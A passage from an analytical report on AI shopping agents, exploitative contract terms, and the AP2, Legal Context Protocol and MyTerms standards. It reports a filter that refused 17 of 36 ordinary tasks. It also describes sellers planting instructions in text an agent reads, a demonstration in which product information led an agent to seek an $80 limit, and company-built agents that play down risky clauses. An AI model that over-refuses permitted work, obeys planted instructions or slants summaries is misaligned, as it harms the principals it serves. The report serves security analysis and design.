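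Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested a broader filter called MirrorGuard, which checks the screen and the agent's reasoning before each action. Their 300 tasks begin with a harmless request from the user, and the danger appears only while the agent is working. On 50 especially difficult tasks, MirrorGuard cut the failure rate from 100% to 24% for one small model and from 96% to 70% for another. The protection came partly from refusing too much. With the first model, MirrorGuard rejected 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

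Bansal and colleagues found that a longer list of offers does not by itself make an agent compare them. Ordinary software could collect offers until a deadline, calculate the total cost of each and show them to the model together. It could also ask the model to choose twice, with the order reversed the second time, and consult the principal if the answers differed. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule, which would take some time and computing power.

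| Weakness | Defence | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking and giving in to pressure | Li and Shi's seven rules | In Liu's test of one model, fewer breaches | Deals fell from 59% to 26% of scenarios, and faithful success by 7 points |
| Making unauthorised deals | Liu's program that checks binding steps | Nearly all such deals disappeared | No significant gain in faithful success |
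| Carrying out harmful steps during a task | MirrorGuard, tested by Ding and colleagues | Failures fell by 26 and 76 points in two models | Refused 47% of ordinary tasks with one model |
| Leaking and believing false claims | Huang and colleagues' training | Leakage fell by 31 to 44 points in the 8B models | No loss on four maths and story tests of a smaller model; requires access to the model's weights |
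| Taking the first offer | More offers to choose from | None of the intended kind | Customers' gain fell by up to 65.4% in the models reported |

### Terms that exploit an agent without deceiving it

A seller can also exploit an agent while stating every term truthfully. Suppose buyers' agents rank map-data services by monthly price. A seller could replace a price of $55 a month with $15 a month plus a $120 activation fee. A customer who stays for three months pays $165 either way, but the second offer looks far cheaper to the agents. If the seller then raised the fee to $200, the customer would pay $245 over three months for data worth $210 to them, and an agent that looks only at the monthly price would still prefer the offer.

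None of the defences against lies would help with a clearly stated activation fee. The fee leaves none of the evidence by which a filter or a court might recognise planted instructions or false credentials, and the same offer might suit a customer who stays for five years.

Researchers have begun to test parts of this problem. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) comes closest. It simulates a subscription market in which two sellers use complicated prices, and compares AI buyers that receive verified total payments with AI buyers that receive a calculator. The program that generates the offers also supplies the correct totals, so the experiment leaves out the work of extracting and checking them, which may be the hardest part when the fees are spread over several documents. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulates a related process, in which sellers adapt to customers'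 use of AI assistants.

Ding and colleagues included 13 tasks on deceptive agreements, where an agent might accept exploitative terms without reading them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed eight of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed ten, and all six open models failed every one. A task counted as failed if the model failed any of three attempts, so the failure rate per attempt may be lower. But the stronger Claude model failed all three attempts on as many tasks as the weaker one, which suggests that greater general ability would not be enough to solve the problem.

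When the Claude models in this study refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. An agent usually encounters access terms near the end of a purchase, after it has found a service and filled in the forms. It may therefore be least likely to object when it is about to bind its principal.

Studies of manipulative web design point to similar weaknesses. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that agents fell for a single manipulative feature 41% of the time on average. *SusBench* (2025), which added such features to 55 real websites, found that both people and agents were most vulnerable to preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information. Sellers also commonly use these to add a renewal or an extra service to a sale. But these studies test page design, and none of this work tests an agent focused mainly on price against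 a seller that drafts a full agreement.

Disclosure rules solve only part of the problem. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a US rule on total prices for short-term lodging and event tickets allows sellers to leave out taxes and shipping until just before the customer agrees to pay. An agent may therefore be unable to tell from a compliant page whether the purchase fits its budget. Unlike most people, though, an agent can be instructed to stop whenever it cannot put an upper limit on the total.

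For access terms, that limit should include everything the customer must pay before they can leave. The 12-month map-data offer would then count as $480, not $40, and the offer with the $200 activation fee as at least $215 for the first month. This rule would also reject some good services. For example, Google's map terms charge for use above a free threshold, so an agent could put an upper limit on the cost only if it could cap how much the firm uses. The total also wouldn't account for an arbitration clause or permission to train a model on the customer's data.

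## The Agent Payments Protocol and limits on an agent's authority

When a user writes a spending limit into an agent's instructions, the agent alone decides whether to obey it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, has the user approve a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy, called a mandate. The seller and the payment companies then compare each purchase with the mandate before any money moves. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent sellers and others from planting instructions in the text an agent reads, so it treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker.

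AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from April 2026, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", a screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. No language model may run that screen, and all checks must happen in ordinary, predictable code.

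### What the mandates contain

A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each has a closed form for one finished order and an open form that sets limits for an order the agent has yet to find.

| Mandate | Contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | The user | The merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method, dates and repeat payments | The user | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
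| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed record of the order, with a fingerprint of that record | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The merchant |
| Closed payment | The same fingerprint, the payee, the amount and the card or account | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the order record, so it changes if anyone alters the record. The fingerprint ties the payment to one order, so a thief cannot use the payment mandate for a different one. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so anyone who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key.

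AP2 allows either the user or the company that supplies the agent to sign a mandate. If the company signs, it does so after the user has approved the mandate on the company's own screen, and the merchant has to trust the company that the user agreed. If the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, the merchant does not need to trust each agent company separately.

### One purchase, step by step

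Suppose the firm that needs three months of map data wants its agent to buy a plan unsupervised, still with its old limit of $50 a month.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the product codes of two acceptable map-data plans and their sellers. The other allows one payment a month of up to $50.
2. The trusted surface shows both mandates to an employee, who approves them with a fingerprint scan and leaves.
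3. The agent picks the plan that costs $40 a month for at least 12 months. The seller signs a record of the order and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent fills in the closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures and the limits. Since $40 is less than $50, it issues a payment token for this order.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, whose software confirms that the product and the seller are on the list.
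7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the order and collects $40.
8. The processor and the seller return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Every check succeeds, and the firm now owes $480 for data worth $210 to it.

When the employee is present, the agent assembles the order first and needs no open mandates. The trusted surface shows the finished order, the employee approves it, and the same parties check the closed mandates. The employee can then notice the 12-month minimum, but only if the seller put it in the order record and the screen displays it. AP2 does not prescribe what that record contains. One encoded sample in the documentation includes links to the seller's privacy policy and terms of service. The seller's signature covers the links but not the text behind them, so the seller could rewrite the terms without invalidating the signature.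 Separate protocols try to close this gap by recording the terms themselves.

If the user is absent and the seller's software cannot determine whether an order meets the limits, the software returns an error. The agent can then ask the user to approve the finished order directly.

### What a mandate enforces and what it leaves open

The table compares the main access terms with the limits that version 0.2 defines.

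| Term | Limit available in AP2 |
|---|---|
| Price | A range for each payment and a budget for repeated payments |
| Seller and product | Lists of allowed merchants and product codes |
| Timing | Payment dates, and an expiry date for the mandate |
| Minimum period and renewal | None |
| Data use | None |
| Liability and disputes, including arbitration | None |

AP2 does have a setting for recurring payments, but it governs how often the agent may reuse its mandate, not how long the contract runs. If the firm had set a budget of $150, the credential provider would have approved three payments of $40 and refused the fourth, which would have brought the total to $160. The firm would still owe the seller that fourth payment and the eight after it, because the budget doesn't change the contract.

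Product codes give some indirect control over duration. If a seller uses different codes for its monthly and annual plans, the mandate can list just the monthly code. Someone must find and check the plan first, so this is less useful when the agent is supposed to do the search.

Anyone can define a new kind of limit for AP2, such as a maximum contract length, by giving it a name, a format and a method of checking it. Software that encounters a limit it does not recognise must treat the check as failed. This default is safe, but it makes new limits inconvenient for the first people to use them. Until sellers support a maximum contract length, for example, an agent with that limit in its mandate would have to involve its user in nearly every purchase.

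The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, so a ban on arbitration clauses would depend on software run by the company that wrote the clause. The credential provider is more independent, but it sees the payment and not the contract. It could enforce a limit on total cost only if the merchant had to state that total in the signed order. Websites sent browsers meaningless P3P policies when nobody penalised them for it, and merchants might similarly state false totals. A signed false total would at least be good evidence against the merchant. A merchant that has checked a mandate would also struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had wider authority.

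Some protection against overspending still depends on the agent's own software. Kasbah's visitors could overspend because each of their agents had a separate limit, and an AP2 agent could also overspend by using one mandate for several orders at once. The specification forbids this and suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code, outside the language model. It allows the payment companies to reject overlapping orders but does not require them to.

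### Published security analyses

Signatures protect a mandate after someone has signed it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong before signing. It catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rates eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. The ratings assume the operator has added no defences of its own.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant claims in its product information that the purchase may need a spending limit of up to $80. The part of the user's agent that should object has become too lenient after an update, so it passes the request on. The trusted surface shows the $80 limit, the user accepts the explanation and approves the limit, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

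The draft mandate in this demonstration also lost its list of permitted payees, so the agent could pay anyone. AP2 blocks a purchase if the mandate contains an unknown limit, but allows it if a limit is missing. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state when a restriction is absent, and reject any amount above what the user originally asked for. They had to build their own test system and used a scripted user, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not that people would often fall for it.

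In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that would break a stated rule. Across 86 cases from all four protocols combined, they reproduced 46 known or test problems and found 40 new ones. More generally, they found that steps can each be valid and still add up to a purchase, payment or delivery that the user never authorised. A flaw in a model may not be exploitable in a finished product, but the researchers confirmed ten of their findings with working code or other concrete evidence. They also designed and rechecked a repair for each rule violation they kept.

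### Card networks, authenticated delegation and adoption

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell them from other automated visitors. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a registered agent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2 because it records what the cardholder authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is planning a shared service for such records. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), companies involved in a payment could look up the cardholder's authorisation before, during and after it. All these schemes focus on who is paying and whether the payment is permitted, so they would help little with an arbitration clause.

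Tobin South and colleagues proposed a broader approach in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry separate tokens that identify its user, describe the agent and state what the user has delegated to it. They also suggest turning limits written in everyday language into access rules that software can enforce and people can review. Their approach could cover an agent that opens a free account in exchange for its user's data, where there is almost nothing to check against a payment mandate.

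AP2 has many supporters but little confirmed use. PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* that more than 60 firms backed the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. In spring 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised passkeys. But in late July Lumar, a software company that tracks such standards, knew only of early pilots and had found no verified use in live commerce by an outside company. Aviv and colleagues also found no complete public deployment to test. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online orders, makes AP2 optional and activates it only when both the merchant and the agent's platform support it.

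Low demand for agent payments in general does not explain this well. A rival protocol called x402, which lets programs pay for individual web requests, had more than 75 million reported transactions in 30 days, according to Jiang and colleagues. That figure includes payments of any size and does not measure how many people used the protocol. Card networks are also working directly with AI companies. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that Visa has connected its agent payments to ChatGPT. Mastercard's chief executive has described a broad partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS predicts that several protocols will coexist, which would make a customer's limits depend on which one the seller supports.

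### A better mandate for the map data

The firm's original instruction, to pay no more than $50 a month, omitted everything that made the 12-month offer a bad one. A better mandate would start from the total cost. For a monthly price *p*, a minimum period of *m* months and a one-off fee *f*, the three-month project costs

total = *f* + *p* × max(3, *m*)

provided that someone cancels on time. The firm values the data at $210, so it might choose these settings:

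| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Total exposure | Refuse anything above $190, including fees and every month the firm must pay for |
| Maximum duration | Three months, after which the firm must be able to stop all payments |
| Forbidden clauses | Price rises during the three months, use of the firm's data to train AI models, unlimited liability for the firm |
| Accepted clauses | A list of ordinary terms that the firm has reviewed |
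| Ask the principal | If the total is above $150, or a clause is on neither list |
| Cancellation | Cancel before the fourth month and keep the confirmation |
| Expiry | The agent may use this mandate for seven days |

The next table applies both mandates to five offers. Except for the last one, assume that all their clauses are on the accepted list.

| Offer | Total | Old $50 cap | New mandate |
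|---|---|---|---|
| $40 a month, 12-month minimum | $480 | Accept | Refuse |
| $15 a month plus a $200 activation fee | $245 | Accept | Refuse |
| $55 a month, cancel at any time | $165 | Refuse | Ask |
| $45 a month, cancel at any time | $135 | Accept | Accept |
| $45 a month, cancel at any time, but the seller may inspect the firm's computers | $135 | Accept | Ask |

The old cap produces the wrong result for the first three offers. AP2 could already enforce the expiry date and a $190 budget on actual payments, but most of the other fields would need new types of limit.

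The mandate still doesn't make the agent look for the best deal. An agent that finds the $45 plan first could accept it without noticing one at $35, and in the bargaining experiments, agents tended to try less hard when their budget was larger. The limits should also stay private where possible. AP2 helps by sending the payment mandate to the credential provider and the processor instead of the merchant. But a merchant may act as its own payment processor. It could then learn after the sale that the firm would have paid more, and use that the next time it quotes the firm a price.

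### When to ask a person

A second limit is for the agent to ask the principal when the written limit cannot settle a case. Many consumers seem to want this. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Companies also have legal reasons to ask. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that UETA lets people undo some errors and that companies' terms cannot override this rule. It therefore advises the companies behind shopping agents to use confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits.

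An approval prompt protects people only if they read it, and most people accept terms of service after less than a minute. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but the company named approval fatigue as a reason to automate some of these decisions.

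Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) provides better evidence, from more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They ignored at most about a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. People therefore respond to some warnings, and the warnings' design and frequency probably account for part of the difference. Users are more likely to heed a screen that reads "You will owe $480 and cannot cancel for 12 months" than a request to approve a purchase "under the attached terms".

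Asking the user also takes time. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The tickets may sell out while the agent waits for a reply. Subscriptions rarely sell out, so an agent that accepts access terms can usually wait, unless it has stopped in the middle of a larger job that needs the service.

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Let *q* be the probability that the principal would refuse the deal if fully informed, *r* the probability that the principal notices the problem when asked, and *L* the loss from a bad deal. Let *c* be the cost of the principal's time, *d* the probability that a good offer disappears during the wait, and *G* the gain from a good deal. Asking is worthwhile if

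*q* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *G*

This assumes that the principal never rejects a good deal by mistake. For the map data, *L* is $270 and *G* is $45. Suppose that one deal in ten is bad, five minutes of an employee's time cost $5, and 5% of good offers disappear. If the employee catches half of the bad deals, asking saves $13.50 on average and costs about $7. If the employee has grown used to clicking "approve" and catches only a fifth, asking saves $5.40, which is less than it costs. Unnecessary questions can lower *r*, which makes the necessary ones less useful.

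### Clauses that nobody listed

Any list of forbidden clauses will be incomplete, because sellers can write clauses that the principal never imagined. The firm's list, for example, would not have included the seller's right to inspect the firm's computers. The usual solution is to let the agent accept only clauses on an approved list and require it to refuse everything else or refer it to the principal. A new clause then causes a delay instead of an unwanted commitment. AP2 does the opposite for contract terms, so a mandate that doesn't mention arbitration permits it.

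The reply is sound, but the agent can end up asking a great many questions. Suppose an agreement has 40 clauses and each has a 5% chance of being missing from the approved list. If the chances are independent, 87% of agreements will contain at least one unlisted clause (1 − 0.95^40), which the agent will have to refer to the customer. At 1% per clause, 33% will. A longer approved list therefore prevents many questions, but an individual customer is unlikely to write one.

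The agent also has to recognise what a clause does. A language model might mistake an unusual renewal clause for an ordinary one on the list and accept it without asking the firm. Even if it classifies every clause correctly, two clauses that are acceptable separately can be harmful together. The firm might accept a three-month minimum in one contract and the seller's right to change prices in another, but a contract with both would let the seller raise the price while the firm could not leave. The agent would need to check the combined effect, for example by calculating the most the firm could owe if the seller used every right in the contract.

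The agent can ask fewer questions if it is allowed to accept unfamiliar clauses in cheap deals. This works if the customer can lose no more than the subscription price, but not if a clause makes the customer pay the seller's legal costs, because even a free service can include such a clause and the bill has no upper limit.

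## The Legal Context Protocol and MyTerms: finding, choosing and recording terms

A seller's signed order in AP2 can include a link to its terms of service, but the seller can still change the text at that link. Two standards from 2026 deal with these terms. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) gives a service's terms a fixed location and lets both sides prove later which version applied. Under MyTerms, the person rather than the service proposes the terms, choosing from a public list of privacy agreements, and the service accepts or declines.

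### One file with one required field

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) on 24 June 2026. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, payment systems record what an agent paid and identity systems record who acted, but neither records the terms. People who make a deal usually leave behind messages, drafts and signed copies. Across millions of automated purchases, such evidence may be missing, incomplete or different on each side.

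A service adopts the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) by placing a small file, *legal-context.json*, at a standard address on its website. *The Standard*, LCP's core text, requires only one field in that file, "terms", which links to the service's terms. The link must lead to a separate file that an agent can download, in any format, and not to a section of a web page. The agent can therefore find the terms and keep a copy.

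Version 1.4 of the draft Legal Context Protocol specification has four levels. The first needs only the required field, and the other three are optional.

| Level | What the service adds | What the agent does | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | A link to its terms | Reads the terms, then buys or leaves | That the terms were available |
| 2. Provable | A hash of the terms file | Computes the hash itself, compares the two and saves the file | Which text applied |
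| 3. Signed | A demand for explicit acceptance | Signs the hash, the details of the deal and the time | Which key accepted that text, and when |
| 4. Integrated | Its dispute procedure, returns process and contacts | Checks these against the customer's rules | Where and how to pursue a complaint |

The hash is a fingerprint like the one in AP2, but computed from the terms file. The Legal Context Protocol describes how to use it with the payment protocol x402. The service includes the hash in its demand for payment. The agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares the two. If the hashes match, the agent saves the file and pays, and the service repeats the hash in its confirmation.

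Recording the hash with the payment protects the customer if the service later produces a different text, because the customer can hash the saved copy and show that it matches the record. Comparing the file with the hash before payment proves little by itself, since the service supplies both and could replace them together. The customer has to keep the copy, because the hash cannot recreate a lost file. A free account involves no payment to record the hash with, so the two sides would need some other record, such as a signed acceptance.

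The hash also covers only the one file. If the terms refer to a separate price list, the seller can change the list without affecting the hash. And if the terms let the service raise its prices, as Google's map terms do, the record proves that the customer agreed to that clause as well.

### Proof of a bad deal

The American Arbitration Association says LCP neither sets terms nor advises anyone on them. The protocol is not part of the payment process, and it does not slow or block deals. It provides evidence of what was agreed but does not make the agreement enforceable.

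Suppose the seller of the 12-month map-data plan adopts LCP at the second level. The firm's agent finds the terms, confirms that the hash matches and pays the first $40. The firm is still committed to paying a total of $480 for data worth $210 to it, and the seller now has strong proof that the terms included the minimum period.

The Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice* page gives a more favourable example, also invented. A hospital's agent orders an MRI scanner for $185,000, but the manufacturer delivers a $95,000 model and claims that the agent ordered that one. An arbitrator tells the manufacturer to deliver the right machine or to refund the price and pay $15,000 in damages. The most important evidence, according to the page, is the manufacturer's signed order for the right model. The hash covers the manufacturer's general terms, which would not normally specify the model. The order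 record therefore resolves this dispute, and AP2 already provides one. LCP mainly adds proof of which terms and arbitration rules apply.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) may make it easier to hold customers to terms they never saw. Under LCP's Level 1, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase has consented to them. Appendix E is more cautious, acknowledging that no binding authority settles whether such a purchase commits the agent's principal, and that consumer law can override the terms. But a customer who argues that a seller hid its terms will have a weaker case if the seller published them at the one address every agent is supposed to check.

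### Who stops a risky purchase

The buyer's own software can halt expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS attributed this halt to the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) in September 2026, but the AAA says the protocol does not block deals. LCP's *Buyer Policy* page describes rules that a customer can give an agent, but the page is advisory and the standard requires no such policy. An agent without one can buy anything that its other controls allow.

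A buyer policy resembles the better mandate for the map data. It can limit the amount, the contract length and recurring payments, and list acceptable courts and arbitration bodies. Before the agent commits to a deal, its software checks the deal against these rules, then proceeds, refuses or asks a person. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a company lets its agent sign commitments of less than $10,000. When a service requires a minimum spend of $25,000 a year, the software stops until an employee reviews and approves the terms.

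The policy matters most at the third level, where the agent signs. The Legal Context Protocol warns that a buyer who signs without a policy gives the service "unilateral control over what the buyer commits to". It recommends asking a person about any deal above a set amount, any new jurisdiction or arbitration body, and any first purchase from a seller. The last rule would suit a company that buys repeatedly from the same suppliers, but an agent that shops around would have to ask almost every time it found a better offer from a new seller.

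The policy software works from separate data fields, such as the jurisdiction and the amount, instead of the wording of the terms, which protects it from instructions that a seller has planted in the text. But it can enforce a limit only if the relevant figure appears in a field. The fields in the Legal Context Protocol's *Schema* cover disputes, returns and contacts, but not the minimum period, renewal or total cost. Those figures would have to come from the seller's offer, or from a language model that reads the terms and might follow a planted instruction.

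The protection is weaker still at the first level. In Appendix A, the software checks which country's law applies to a small purchase, but the service's file contains only the link, so something has to read the jurisdiction from the linked document.

A field can also misdescribe the terms. If a service named one arbitration body in the file and another in the document, the hash would still match. P3P had a similar weakness, since websites could send browsers a short policy that did not match the full one.

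### How MyTerms works

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also sets the standard for Wi-Fi, approved MyTerms in November 2025 and published it on 20 January 2026. Its formal name is IEEE 7012-2025. Under the standard, which IEEE (2026) titled *Standard for Machine Readable Personal Privacy Terms*, the individual is always the first party to the contract and an organisation is always the second. An exchange has four steps:

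1. The person chooses an agreement from a public list. A neutral body with no financial interest in the terms keeps the list.
2. The person's agent proposes that agreement to the service.
3. The service accepts, declines, or answers with one alternative from the same list. If it offers an alternative, the person's agent accepts or ends the exchange.
4. If they agree, both agents sign and each side keeps an identical copy. If not, the person's agent records the refusal.

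The list follows the example of Creative Commons, which offers artists a few standard copyright licences. Doc Searls, who chaired the working group, wrote on ProjectVRM that the non-profit Customer Commons should do the same for privacy. Each agreement comes in a plain-language version, a legal version and one that software can read.

The strictest sample agreement for ordinary services is SD-BASE (SD stands for "service delivery"). It lets a service use personal data only to provide what the person asked for. The service may not analyse the person's use, track or profile the person, or share data with other companies. Anything the agreement does not expressly allow is forbidden. Under the principles behind the samples, the service deletes the data when the agreement ends unless national rules require otherwise.

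Other agreements add permissions in a fixed order. SD-BASE-A allows analytics, SD-BASE-AT adds tracking, and SD-BASE-ATP adds profiling. A fifth step adds sharing anonymised data with other companies. Each of the five steps comes in two versions, only one of which requires the service to let the person take their data elsewhere, so there are ten agreements in total. If people could combine the four permissions freely, there would be 32. The shorter list is easier to use, but someone willing to share anonymised data but not to allow profiling has no agreement to choose.

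The firm that needs map data cannot use MyTerms, because the first party has to be a human being. A freelance developer could use it, but only for the part of the deal that concerns personal data. The developer's chosen terms would override the service's terms of use and privacy policy, but the service's own terms would presumably still set the price and the minimum period.

### One counter-offer

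Both P3P and MyTerms began with the idea that software would settle privacy terms, but the W3C later dropped negotiation from P3P, and IEEE put it outside the scope of MyTerms from the start. A service may still offer a single alternative, which leaves some room for strategy. In IEEE's example, a person prefers SD-BASE but would also accept SD-BASE-AT, and the website rejects SD-BASE. The agent agrees if the website then asks for SD-BASE-AT or anything stricter, but the exchange ends if it asks for profiling as well.

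IEEE expects this rule to make a service state its best offer at once. But the service also has the advantage of making the last offer. Suppose 100 people propose SD-BASE, and all would accept tracking if pressed. Tracking earns the service 1 cent a person, and tracking with profiling earns 2 cents. If 40 people would accept profiling, the service earns 80 cents by asking for it and 100 cents by asking only for tracking, so it asks only for tracking. If 60 would accept profiling, asking for it earns 120 cents, so the service does, and the other 40 people get no agreement. One round of offers therefore protects people from profiling only if enough of them would refuse it.

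A service may also lose very little by refusing. Under the standard, a service that declines cannot shut people out of free or public information, and people may decide to use the site anyway. The site would then keep its visitors without having a MyTerms agreement with them.

### The draft protocol

IEEE left the technical method open. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026), a draft that was due to expire on 21 November 2026, proposes one. Under the draft, the service first publishes a list of the agreements it requires and the others it supports. The person's agent compares that list with the person's choices, signs an agreement and sends it back. The agent must not reveal anything beyond what it signs, because a site could otherwise recognise people by their lists of preferences.

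The table shows how the draft settles four cases.

| Person accepts | Service requires | Service also supports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-BASE | SD-BASE | SD-BASE-A | SD-BASE |
| SD-BASE-A | SD-BASE | SD-BASE-A | SD-BASE |
| SD-BASE and SD-BASE-A | SD-BASE | SD-BASE-A | SD-BASE-A |
| SD-BASE | SD-BASE-A | None | The agent informs the person that they must sign SD-BASE-A to continue |

In the third case, the agent binds the person unwisely. The service would have accepted SD-BASE, but the agent allows analytics too because the person listed both agreements as acceptable. The person would have refused analytics had they known that the service did not insist on it. Oddly, listing only the weaker agreement would have got them the stricter one. The draft could fix this by having the agent sign the strictest agreement that both sides accept.

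In the fourth case, the person faces the same take-it-or-leave-it choice as on most websites today. That also seems to conflict with IEEE's rule on free and public information.

The draft has three levels of signing. At the lowest level, the person ticks a box on the service's page and trusts the service to store the choice, which is little different from clickwrap. At the second, the agent signs with a private key. The third adds a record that lets an outsider confirm the signature without reading the agreement. None of the levels shows whether the service keeps its promise. An agent can show that a website promised not to track its user, but it would need other evidence to show that the website tracked the user anyway.

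Curtis also requires the agent to alert the person when a site requests an agreement through the browser, unless the person has already approved that site. The draft prohibits a single approval for all sites. These rules stop an agent from signing agreements on every site without the person noticing, but someone who visits many new sites could face as many prompts as they now get from cookie banners.

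Even the sample names differ. IEEE's most permissive agreement, SD-BASE-ATP-S3P, covers only anonymised data, while Curtis's, SD-BASE-ATP3, allows "3rd-party sharing" without that limit. Both lists are illustrations and easy to correct, but a shared list works only if everyone uses the same codes for the same promises. FIPA's predecessor KQML split into dialects because its users did not keep to shared meanings in this way.

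### Why a service would take part

| | Legal Context Protocol | MyTerms |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms apply | The service's | The person's choice from a public list, or one alternative from it |
| Subject | Anything in the service's terms | Personal data |
| What the agent must judge | Whether the whole document is acceptable | Whether the service's answer fits the person's choices |
| What the service gains | Better evidence against customers who dispute the terms | Possibly fewer consent notices, and customers who value privacy |
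| What the service gives up | The ability to claim later that a different text applied | Every use of data that the agreement does not allow |

LCP requires much less of a service. According to its own description, a company can adopt it in five minutes and keep its existing terms. Sellers also have a clear interest in proving what customers agreed to. Wayfair's general counsel, quoted in The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*, expects businesses with many transactions to need enforceable terms for purchases by agents. The AAA has an interest too, because its arbitration rules appear in the specification's examples, and more recorded arbitration clauses could bring it more cases. The AAA plans to let a neutral foundation take over the standard.

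LCP launched with 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM, Wayfair and seven blockchain organisations. That suggests interest in the protocol but doesn't show that anyone uses it. The launch statement names no service that had published the file, although publishing it takes little work. Researchers could easily measure adoption by requesting the file from a large sample of websites.

Persuading websites to adopt MyTerms is harder. IEEE argues that consent notices and the records behind them are expensive, and that a site could attract customers by offering agreements that restrict tracking. But a website that earns most of its money from tracking would lose more than it saved. Companies likewise had little reason to publish honest policies under P3P. Global Privacy Control did better once state law supported it. Businesses covered by California's rules must honor that signal, although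 IEEE describes it as a request that websites may ignore. A MyTerms agreement would bind a service by contract anywhere, but only after the service had chosen to sign it.

IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes a programme of training, certification and pilot projects to close the gap between the standard and "real-world adoption". This suggests that MyTerms is at an earlier stage than LCP, which launched with a reference implementation.

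### Biased agents and unequal bargains

*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, considers what would happen if courts stopped enforcing unread privacy terms. Companies would have to ask for data openly, and people who dislike reading would let AI agents answer for them. According to the article, these agents would mostly turn down bad terms, because companies write terms with regulators and courts in mind and rarely negotiate with individuals. The article identifies two ways companies could regain what they had lost.

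First, companies that want data could supply the agents. Such an agent could play down the risks of a clause, or collect data itself while claiming to explain the terms. App stores could also promote lenient agents over strict ones. The article's evidence is an analogy with search engines, where the line between paid and ordinary results has blurred. This does not show that biased privacy agents already exist, but companies that want data have a clear incentive to build them. The article proposes remedies that include licences for agents, a legal duty of loyalty and agents that governments build or fund.

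Second, even a loyal agent could accept bargains that are unfair when added together. A customer might let a banking app track everything they do on other apps in exchange for a small discount. The discount may be worth it to that customer, but the combined data of millions of people can be worth far more than the bank paid. The article suggests that companies should pay people 66% of the value of their data, but acknowledges that this value is open to dispute and that companies would hire experts to argue for a lower figure. Suppose a bank gives each customer $5 and earns $60 from each customer's data. It would owe each customer $39.60, but only $5.94 if its experts attributed just $9 of those earnings to the data.

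Standard agreements give a biased agent less room to mislead its user. When an agent summarises 40 pages of terms, it can slant the summary in ways that are hard to detect. If it signs SD-BASE-ATP, anyone who knows the code can see that it has allowed profiling. A consumer group could run an agent on 100 test sites and count how often it signed each agreement. IEEE also requires the agent to answer only to the person it represents and to start from the most restrictive setting.

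These rules bind only developers who follow the standard. A company could still distribute an agent that recommends the most permissive agreement to every user. Standard terms make that bias easier to expose, but someone has to look for it. Companies would also have a reason to influence the wording of the public list, since changes could affect everyone who relied on it, so it is very important that the body that keeps the list is independent.

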